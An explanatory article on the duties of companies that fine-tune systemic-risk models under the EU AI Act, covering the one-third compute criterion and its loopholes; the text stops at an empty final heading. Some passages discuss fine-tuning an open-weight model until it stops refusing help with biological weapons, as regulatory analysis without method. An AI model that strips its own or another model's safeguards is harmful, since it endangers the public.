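# Duties of companies that fine-tune systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

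## The EU rules on AI models and the question they left open for fine-tuners

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the models underneath those products, which are large trained networks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral develop and other businesses build on. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider". Providers have a set of duties, which for the most capable models include working to reduce large-scale risks and adversarial testing (red-teaming), in which testers try to make the model cause or assist harm.

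Many companies fine-tune AI models, meaning they take a model someone else developed and train it further. The lawmakers wrote almost nothing about this. When they adopted the Act in 2024, it was unclear whether a company that fine-tunes one of the most capable models had to repeat the original developer's testing and risk work, do a smaller part of it, or do none. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on AI models through its AI Office, has since answered only part of that question.

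### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. The original developer sets them in pre-training, during which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with this large pre-training run and includes anything the same developer later does to the model. The guidelines treat training by another company separately.

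A fine-tuner can change a finished model's weights in several ways. Continued pre-training, usually the most demanding, repeats the same prediction exercise on a large new body of text, such as Finnish newspapers or decades of case law, to give the model knowledge it lacked. Supervised fine-tuning needs far less data. The company collects examples, often a few thousand, of requests paired with the answers it wants, and trains the model to produce similar answers. This mostly teaches the model a task, a format or a tone. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a person, a second model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because the model has to generate a great many attempts, this can use a lot of computation even when the company supplies little data.

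Fine-tuners can do any of these with fewer computing resources by using adapters. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra numbers. In low-rank adaptation, the common version, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights (about 16.8 million numbers) might get a correction made from two thin tables totaling 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Fine-tuning is awkward for the law because it produces different weights, and the original developer ran its safety tests on the old ones. Prompting gives the model instructions for one conversation and leaves its weights unchanged. Building a product on a model can also leave them unchanged. A company can add an interface, a search over its own documents and a few tools, and send every question to the original developer's model. Under the Act, that company may be the provider of an AI *system*, with duties from other chapters, while the developer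 remains the provider of the model.

### General-purpose models and systemic-risk models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb under which a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation) and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The definition prevails over this rule, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but falls outside the definition if transcribing is all it does well. However, the Commission accepts in its questions and answers on the Act that a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task may keep the generality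 that the definition requires.

*CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that chapter of the AI Act with its recitals, sets out what Article 53 requires of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

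For models that do, Article 55 adds four heavier duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Under recital 114, providers should evaluate the model, particularly before it first goes on the market, and continue to assess and mitigate risks throughout its life.

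The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale down the chain of companies and products that depend on the model. A chatbot that gives one customer bad advice falls far short of this definition. Recital 110's examples include offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The recital also lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the things that influence systemic risk,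 and fine-tuners may remove them, deliberately or not.

A model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The criteria for designation include the number of users, the size of the training data and the tools the model can access. A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof. The Commission does not accept mitigation of the risks as grounds for an exception, because in its view such a model still poses them and the mitigations count towards the provider's duties.

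Both boundaries can change. The Commission interprets "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models, so the level moves as those models improve. It can also amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

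### The sentence in recital 109

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recital 109 of the AI Act mostly says that a provider's duties should fit the type of provider and that small companies should have simpler ways to comply. Its last sentence says that when a company modifies or fine-tunes a model, the duties of model providers "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". For example, the company could add information on its changes and any new sources of training data to the existing technical documentation.

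The journalist Luca Bertuzzi highlighted this sentence in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, an MLex article published on 13 June 2024. He reported that it was added in the final technical meetings, after the political deal. Throughout the negotiations, European companies had heard that the chapter would apply only to model developers like OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind. In his reading, the addition means that anyone who alters a general-purpose model now falls under the rules in proportion to the alteration.

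The words "limited to" reduce the duties of a company that already counts as a provider. But they also imply that fine-tuners have duties, which no article had stated explicitly. The sentence can therefore be used to limit fine-tuners' duties, but it is equally the best evidence that the chapter covers them at all.

The recital's idea of limiting a fine-tuner's duties to its modification works well enough for documentation, because the fine-tuner can write a supplement. Bertuzzi called documentation perhaps the most straightforward duty. But he wrote that when the original is a systemic-risk model, there was no clarity on whether a downstream company has to repeat the red-teaming or set up a system of risk mitigation just to alter the weights. Red-teaming is hard to limit to the modification because testers attack a whole model, and there is no obvious way to attack only the difference between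 the old weights and the new ones. Lawyers still dispute how far the recital applies to these duties.

Large developers would be able to show compliance by following codes of practice and technical standards, and fine-tuners might do the same, but Bertuzzi also saw no sign that anyone would involve fine-tuners in writing those documents. He doubted that the AI Office could monitor a potentially massive population of fine-tuners. He expected it to concentrate on the top developers and look further down the chain only when something went wrong, or else to check samples of fine-tuned models and rely on scientists to raise the alarm.

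Not everyone Bertuzzi spoke to expected the burden to be large. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, suggested that fine-tuning might significantly change a company's duties only if the resulting application has a purpose that puts people's health or fundamental rights at risk. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would then apply. Bertuzzi noted that the most successful AI companies were closing off their models, which leaves outsiders less to fine-tune. An EU official who had helped draft the Act was less reassuring, and told him that the text contains many hidden "Easter eggs".

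In July 2025 the European Commission addressed who counts as a provider, a question that comes before all of these. It acknowledged that the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, and said that not every modification should make it one. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expected few modifications to meet this test at the time. If that is right, only a handful of fine-tuners would count as providers, rather than the massive population that worried Bertuzzi, although the Commission expects the number to grow as fine-tuners use more compute.

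### Which texts bind

How far a fine-tuner can lean on any of this depends on the kind of text it comes from.

The articles and annexes of the Act are binding law. Articles 51 to 56, the chapter on general-purpose models, contain no rule on fine-tuning. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, as shown in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

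Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as the unofficial guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A fine-tuner can therefore cite recital 109 when arguing about what Article 55 means, but cannot use it to set Article 55 aside.

The Commission's guidelines have less formal standing than that but probably more practical effect. The Commission says that they are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment. It has also announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that stays within them has good reason to expect no trouble from the AI Office. The company still cannot be certain, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may read the Act more strictly or more leniently than the Commission does.

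Codes and standards give a company that already owes duties a way to show that it has met them. A provider may rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard for the same duties) is available. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but a provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must start from the assumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. Following the Code does not give a provider this presumption. A provider can also use neither and prove compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission will assess.

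The binding articles on general-purpose models do not mention fine-tuners. Only the recitals and the guidelines do, and these are not binding.

### The dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them, including with fines. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is of little use to a company fine-tuning an older model today, because if its version counts as a new model with a new provider, the grace period depends on when that version goes on the market.

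The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay the main rules on high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The dates for general-purpose models are unchanged.

The amendment replaced only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6). The old version allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. The new version removes that power and leaves the Commission to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Lawmakers said they made the change because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The July 2025 text of the guidelines still describes the old power.

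The lawmakers did not settle the position of fine-tuners when they revised the Act. Under the revised Article 25, when another company takes over as provider of a high-risk AI system, the initial provider generally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The chapter on general-purpose models contains no matching duty towards a company that fine-tunes such a model.

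## Deciding whether a fine-tuner has become a provider

The duties in Chapter V fall on providers, so a fine-tuner must first work out whether it is one. Under Article 3(3), a provider may have developed the model itself or had someone else develop it. Recital 97 adds that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a paper on the boundary between models and systems, infers from these two provisions that a company that modifies a model can be its provider. The paper does not specify how large the modification has to be.

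Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), think the Act is much better read as covering fine-tuners than as leaving them out altogether. The case for leaving them out is that Article 25, the rule on when one company takes over another's duties, mentions only high-risk AI systems. But the original provider often knows nothing about the fine-tuning, so it makes little sense to give the duties to that provider. Recital 109 also refers to "value chain obligations", and there is no value chain if one company does everything. And if only original providers owed duties, a company could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

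The Commission also thinks that fine-tuners can become providers, and its guidelines are the only official account of when they do. It approved a draft on 18 July 2025 and adopted the text on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a University of Trento summary, also gives November as the adoption date. Paragraph numbers differ between the versions, so the one-third criterion is in paragraph 60 of the adopted text and paragraph 63 of the July draft. The Commission's library page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gives only the July date. It lists no 2026 revision, and neither did the page's Swedish version in late August 2026.

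A fine-tuner can answer the questions below in order. A "no" to any of them means that the fine-tuner is not the provider, with one exception that concerns models whose developers have excluded the EU.

### Is the company separate from the original provider?

The European Commission counts a company as a downstream modifier only if it is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". A contractor that OpenAI pays to fine-tune an OpenAI model is acting on OpenAI's behalf, so its work is part of the same model's lifecycle, and OpenAI remains the provider however much training the contractor does. If a bank hires a consultancy to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and releases the result under the bank's name, the bank is the potential provider because it had the model developed.

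Hacker and Holweg would go further and treat a company as the provider just for putting its own name on someone else's model, by analogy with the Act's branding rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it offers its staff "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it offers them "UnicornGPT". This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), because a company that only relabels a model has neither developed it nor had it developed. The Commission's guidelines don't list relabelling as a way to become a provider either.

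### Who controls the weights?

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model only through an API (application programming interface), which connects the customer's software to the developer's servers. The customer uploads examples, the developer's machines run the training, and the customer can then use the customised version without holding its weights. It isn't obvious which of them has modified the model, because the customer chose the data and the aim, but the developer did the training and can inspect or delete the result.

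In a footnote, the European Commission says this needs a case-by-case assessment and that an important factor may be who controls the weights. It gives fine-tuning through an API as an example but does not say what the result would be. The natural reading is that a developer that keeps the weights is modifying its own model. The customised version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third criterion would not apply. Hacker and Holweg's point about original providers not knowing of the fine-tuning is also weak here, since the developer runs it.

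But "may be" is weak wording, and a customer with a contractual right to take the weights elsewhere could rely on it less safely. If a company downloads an open-weight model, the factor clearly favours treating that company as the provider, presumably even if it trains on rented servers.

### Does the result reach the EU market?

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Offering downloads or API access qualifies. The European Commission also lists copying the model onto a customer's infrastructure and building it into a chatbot or mobile app, so a fine-tuner cannot avoid becoming a provider by selling only a finished product. The same rules apply wherever the company is based.

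Under the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal work that is essential to supplying a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer whose fine-tuned model drafts decisions on customers' claims would probably meet both conditions, while a company that uses one to tidy up the minutes of its meetings would meet neither.

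Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses like the minutes, but it also states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* of April 2025 reproduces this passage. Read literally, it removes the exemption for anyone fine-tuning a systemic-risk model. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3, under which only a company that places a model on the market is a provider, and a recital cannot override an article. A cautious company would still not rely on the exemption for such a model. Experiments are safer because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

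The exception mentioned earlier applies regardless of how much training a company does. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use within the EU. If another company builds that model into a system and places the system on the EU market, the European Commission considers that company the provider of the model, even if it has not changed any weights. A fine-tuner should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before calculating its training compute.

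### Has the model changed significantly?

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission draws here on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, which says that important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

A significant change in any one of the three is enough. The wording covers changes in either direction, so a company could meet the test by making a model safer, for example by training it to forget how to make pathogens. But if fine-tuning leaves a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks, it is no longer a general-purpose model, and the AI Office expressly released the fine-tuner from the duties in that case in its April 2025 draft.

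The guidelines do not explain how to measure any of this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, looked for a method in an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not represent the Commission's position. They think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Their preferred measure gives the original and the modified model a score in each of four cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences:

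$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here C_o,i is the original model's score in domain i and C_a,i is the altered model's. If the original scored 4, 4, 3 and 5 and the altered version scored 4, 5, 3 and 3, the distance would be 3. The study leaves it to policymakers to decide what distance is significant.

The alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question, correcting for agreement by chance. This can give a very different result from comparing domain scores, because two models with identical scores may get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer domain scores because breadth makes a model general-purpose, but they acknowledge that these scores are a poor way to detect improvement at just a few tasks. They also point out that a model's tendencies, and with them its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. Both limitations are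 serious for systemic risk, which may depend entirely on a few specific tasks, such as designing a pathogen.

Measuring behaviour directly takes extensive testing, so the study also considers proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data and computation used in the modification. The Commission chose to use the amount of computation.

### The one-third criterion

The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that authorities and downstream companies need documentation of the change. It also expects the fine-tuner to have used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission believes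 the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the original risk assessment doesn't cover it.

The Commission made the threshold relative to treat models equally whatever their size. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. Dividing the fine-tuning compute by the original training compute cancels out the parameters. For ordinary fine-tuning, a company therefore meets the criterion roughly when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

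The one-third threshold is a reasonable measure of the fine-tuner's share of the total training, but the compute needed to pass it grows as developers train larger models. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the Act's own threshold of 10^25.

If the fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of that compute. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the largest models, it is much stricter than the usual test. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP exceeds the fallback, even though it has used only 5% of the original's compute, far below a third.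 Fine-tuners therefore have good reason to ask the original provider for the figure or to document an estimate, although nothing in Chapter V obliges the original provider to answer.

### How the April 2025 draft differed

In the consultation draft, the AI Office had proposed fixed thresholds. The table compares them with the final approach.

| | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
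| Duties of all providers | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| Systemic-risk duties, if the original is a systemic-risk model | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| Systemic-risk duties, if it is not | If original and modification together exceed 10^25 FLOP and the fine-tuner knows or should know the original's compute | No separate rule for fine-tuners |
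| Effect of passing the threshold | Presumption that the fine-tuner is a provider | Indication that the fine-tuner is a provider |
| Further training by the original provider | Could create a distinct model | Always the same model |

The change greatly raised the compute threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider. If the original model took 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold for the general duties is now about a thousand times as high as in the draft. Under the draft, a company that used 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a systemic-risk model would have had the general duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, but not the systemic-risk duties. Under the final text, a fine-tuner of a systemic-risk model takes on both sets of duties at the same threshold.

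Now that the rule on combined compute has been dropped, a company can bring a model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP without meeting the one-third criterion. For example, adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 takes the total past 10^25, but the modification uses only 22% of the original compute. The AI Office had wanted to cover such cases because the original provider, whose model was below the systemic-risk threshold, would never have had to assess systemic risk. Only the broader test of significant change could still make the fine-tuner a provider.

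### Is a third a rule or an indication?

The Commission has described the compute criterion in two ways that don't quite agree. Its guidelines call the criterion "indicative" and say that a case-by-case assessment is always necessary. Its FAQ on the guidelines says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. That sounds like a fixed rule, although the FAQ later repeats that each case needs its own assessment.

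Some commentators treat the one-third threshold as a fixed cutoff, and others treat it as indicative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, says the rules cover modifiers only above a third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, likewise says that modifications below that level don't create a new model. Clifford Chance, another law firm, calls the criterion an indicative baseline in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), and BioDiritto writes that a fine-tuner above a third is "likely" to be the provider.

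There is some support for treating the one-third criterion as a fixed rule. The European Commission expressly accepts that a model below its 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models may still qualify and that one above it may not, but it says nothing similar about the one-third criterion. It also lists a modification that passes the one-third threshold as one of only two events that oblige a provider to notify.

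The indicative reading is still the better one. The Commission calls both figures an "indicative criterion", and it would be odd for the phrase to mean something looser in one section than in the next. It also states the significant-change test first and treats the compute figure as a sign that a modification meets it. On this reading, a company above the one-third threshold can argue that its model has barely changed, but staying below the threshold does not guarantee protection. The FAQ still helps a company below the threshold, because the Commission would have to explain why it was acting against a company that had relied on the Commission's own summary.

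### Small modifications that greatly raise the risk

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight systemic-risk model on a few thousand examples until it stops refusing requests for help with biological weapons. The fine-tuning uses negligible compute, but under the Commission's test a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a fine-tuner a provider. On a plain reading, this company has made such a change.

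Hacker and Holweg's hate-speech example is less convincing on this point. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale, and the risk from one hateful chatbot may meet neither condition. Help with biological weapons fits the definition much better.

The best counterargument draws on the Commission's own reasoning about foreseeability. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute, this implies that it can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Recital 110 mentions the removal of guardrails. On this view, a developer that releases a model's weights should have assumed that someone would train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the risk was already part of the original model.

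This works for stripping out refusals, which is predictable. It works much less well if the fine-tuner adds something the original model lacked, for instance by training it on a laboratory's unpublished pathogen data. Such training might also take very little compute, and the original provider could hardly have assessed it in advance. That fine-tuner would appear to meet the significant-change test, whatever its share of the compute.

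In April 2025 the AI Office could set such cases aside because it assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The Commission did not repeat that assumption in the guidelines. Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning" to check whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. The Commission's wording leaves room for such a check, but the guidelines give fine-tuners no method for it.

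## Calculating whether a modification passes the one-third criterion

To apply the one-third criterion, a company divides the training compute of the modification by the training compute of the original model. For most fine-tuners, the result will be so far below one third that a rough estimate is enough. The details matter for companies that train on trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or run reinforcement learning on a very large scale, because whether their modification passes the criterion can depend on choices that the Commission left open.

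### Two ways to estimate training compute

A company can count operations from the model's architecture or from the hardware it used. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines. The Commission also accepts other methods, as long as the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the architecture-based estimate is

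$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and in about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass).

The hardware-based estimate is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

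where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

U is the least reliable number here. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, a company that assumed 50% would overstate its compute by more than 40%. A company can also enter the wrong peak speed, because chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses, so a company that trains in 8 bits has to enter the higher 8-bit speed.

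In the architecture-based formula, a company that trains only a small adapter still has to enter the size of the whole model as P, because every token also passes through the frozen weights. The usual mistake is to enter only the adapter's size. Adapter training skips calculating updates for the frozen weights, which lowers the formula's multiplier from 6 to about 4. Training 0.4% of the parameters therefore still takes about two-thirds of the compute needed to train all of them on the same data.

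The Commission offers the 6PD shortcut only for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a fraction of its parameters. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so for a mixture-of-experts model, P should count only the parameters active per token. Using the total parameter count instead can inflate the compute estimate thirtyfold.

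### The main example

Suppose a company further trains Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the original training, which matches the estimate in the research institute Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Because this exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the original model has high-impact capabilities. A third of its training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

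| New training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | H100 hours | Cost at $2–3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% | 1,400 | $2,700–4,100 |
| 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 | 33.3% | 7.1 million | $14–21 million |
| 6 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | 8.2 million | $16–25 million |

The chip hours are based on the Commission's assumptions for the H100. The hourly price is an illustrative assumption and excludes the cost of staff, data and failed runs. Training on 6 trillion tokens would take the company about 34 days with 10,000 chips.

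Because P cancels out, the share is the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones. One billion tokens is roughly ten thousand books, far more than most supervised fine-tuning uses. Few companies have five trillion tokens of useful text to add, so a fine-tuner that passes the criterion has probably done continued pre-training on a huge scale or used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data.

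### What counts as training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, and for checking whether a model is one, it means *cumulative* compute. As a general rule, that is all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including:

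- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters;
- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even the samples that the company throws away;
- the earlier training behind any existing weights that the company starts from or merges in.

A company may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, if they only diagnose the model;
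- experiments that improved the model only through what the staff learned from them;
- training the parent models used in distillation, and auxiliary models such as reward models, which score outputs in reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The red-teaming exclusion is sensible because a fine-tuner can test its model as much as it likes without getting closer to the threshold.

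The Commission defines training compute for models but not separately for modifications. The sensible reading is that a company should use the same sense of training compute for the modification and the original model, using cumulative compute if the original is a systemic-risk model and the narrower sense otherwise. Outsiders can rarely tell how much synthetic data the original provider generated and discarded, so estimates from published token counts will tend to understate the original's cumulative compute. This overstates the fine-tuner's share, which errs on the side of caution.

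### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to train on them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6.

Suppose the company in the main example has its 405-billion-parameter model generate 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them all. The training takes 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 26% of the original compute. Generating the attempts takes another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If generation counts toward the total, the share is 34%, and the company narrowly passes the one-third criterion.

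The compute used to generate reinforcement learning attempts very probably counts here. The Commission does not mention these attempts by name, but they are private data that the model generates and then learns from, and the original is a systemic-risk model, so the cumulative sense applies. If the original were not a systemic-risk model, the same run would probably stay at 26%, because generating an attempt changes no weights, so it is hard to say that it "directly" contributes to updating them. The update does depend on the attempts, but if that were enough, the word "directly" would add nothing.

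The gap grows if the company trains on only some of what the model generates. If it uses only a quarter, generation takes more compute than training. Reward models add a smaller uncertainty. The company may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, but the Commission's exclusions do not cover the compute used to run it, so that should probably also count under the general rule.

### Distillation and merging

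Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually called the teacher or parent. The student's developer counts the compute used to train the student and, for cumulative training compute, the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher. The developer does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

This leaves a fairly large loophole. The company in the main example could spend 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 39% of the original compute, turning a private copy of the 405-billion-parameter model into an expert. It could then have the expert generate 300 billion tokens and train a fresh copy of the original on them. Generation and training together take about 10^24 FLOP, or 2.6% of the original compute. If the company releases only this second copy, it stays far below the criterion, although the second copy may have much the same new abilities as the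 expert.

Developers already train models in roughly this way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained nine specialist teachers for its open-weight model Kimi K3 and distilled them into a single model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. This was ordinary engineering, with no sign of an attempt to avoid a threshold, but a fine-tuner that did the same would still benefit from the exclusion. However, the Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change, and it could still find that the student's capabilities had changed significantly, whatever the share of compute.

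A company can merge two compatible models by averaging their weights. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, yet the merged model's cumulative compute includes the training of both. The Commission does not say whether the added model's training compute also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, a hobbyist with a laptop could pass the one-third criterion. It seems more natural to count that compute towards the merged model's total and only the merging itself as the modification, but a company that merges in a heavily trained model shouldn't rely on this reading.

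### Originals of unknown size and originals near 10^25

If the original model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An original of this size is realistic, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. For a systemic-risk original whose training compute is unknown, the Commission's fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. On the assumptions of the main example, a company that knows the original's training compute would reach the threshold after spending about $190 million, and a company that doesn't would reach it after about $4 million.

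The calculation therefore depends heavily on when a company "cannot estimate" the original model's compute. For an open-weight model with a published token count, anyone can apply the formula. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, but in tests on models of known size this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly placed the model above the systemic-risk threshold. Errors this large are well outside the Commission's 30% margin, so a cautious fine-tuner without a better estimate should use the fallback.

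If the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a fine-tuner can take the total past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 without adding a third of the original compute. For example, adding 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute. If the original model used less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fine-tuner that brings the total past 10^25 must have added more than a third.

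The same modification exceeds the fallback threshold. Because the original model is not a systemic-risk model, that threshold is a third of 10^23, and the fine-tuner's 2.5 × 10^24 is 75 times that. The fine-tuner would therefore be a provider if it did not know the original model's compute, but would not be one on the compute criterion if it did.

### Several fine-tuners in a row

Suppose three unconnected companies fine-tune a model in sequence, each starting from the previous company's version. If each adds 30% of the original model's training compute, the total reaches 1.9 times the original, or about 2.2 times if each adds 30% of the compute behind the version it received. None of the three companies passes the one-third threshold, because the European Commission looks at the compute used for "the modification", and each company made only one of the three modifications.

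The guidelines don't say which model counts as "the original model" for the second or third company in a chain. The best candidate is the model that the most recent provider placed on the market. If no earlier fine-tuner has passed the criterion, that is the first model in the chain. If one has, its version is a new model with its own provider, and later companies should presumably measure against that version's larger training compute.

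A company that splits its training into three releases should add together the compute used for all three. It has a weaker case for counting each modification separately than three unrelated companies would. The Commission treats everything that an original provider later does to its own model as part of one lifecycle, and it would be strange to let a fine-tuner start again from zero with each release.

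### How much the error margins matter

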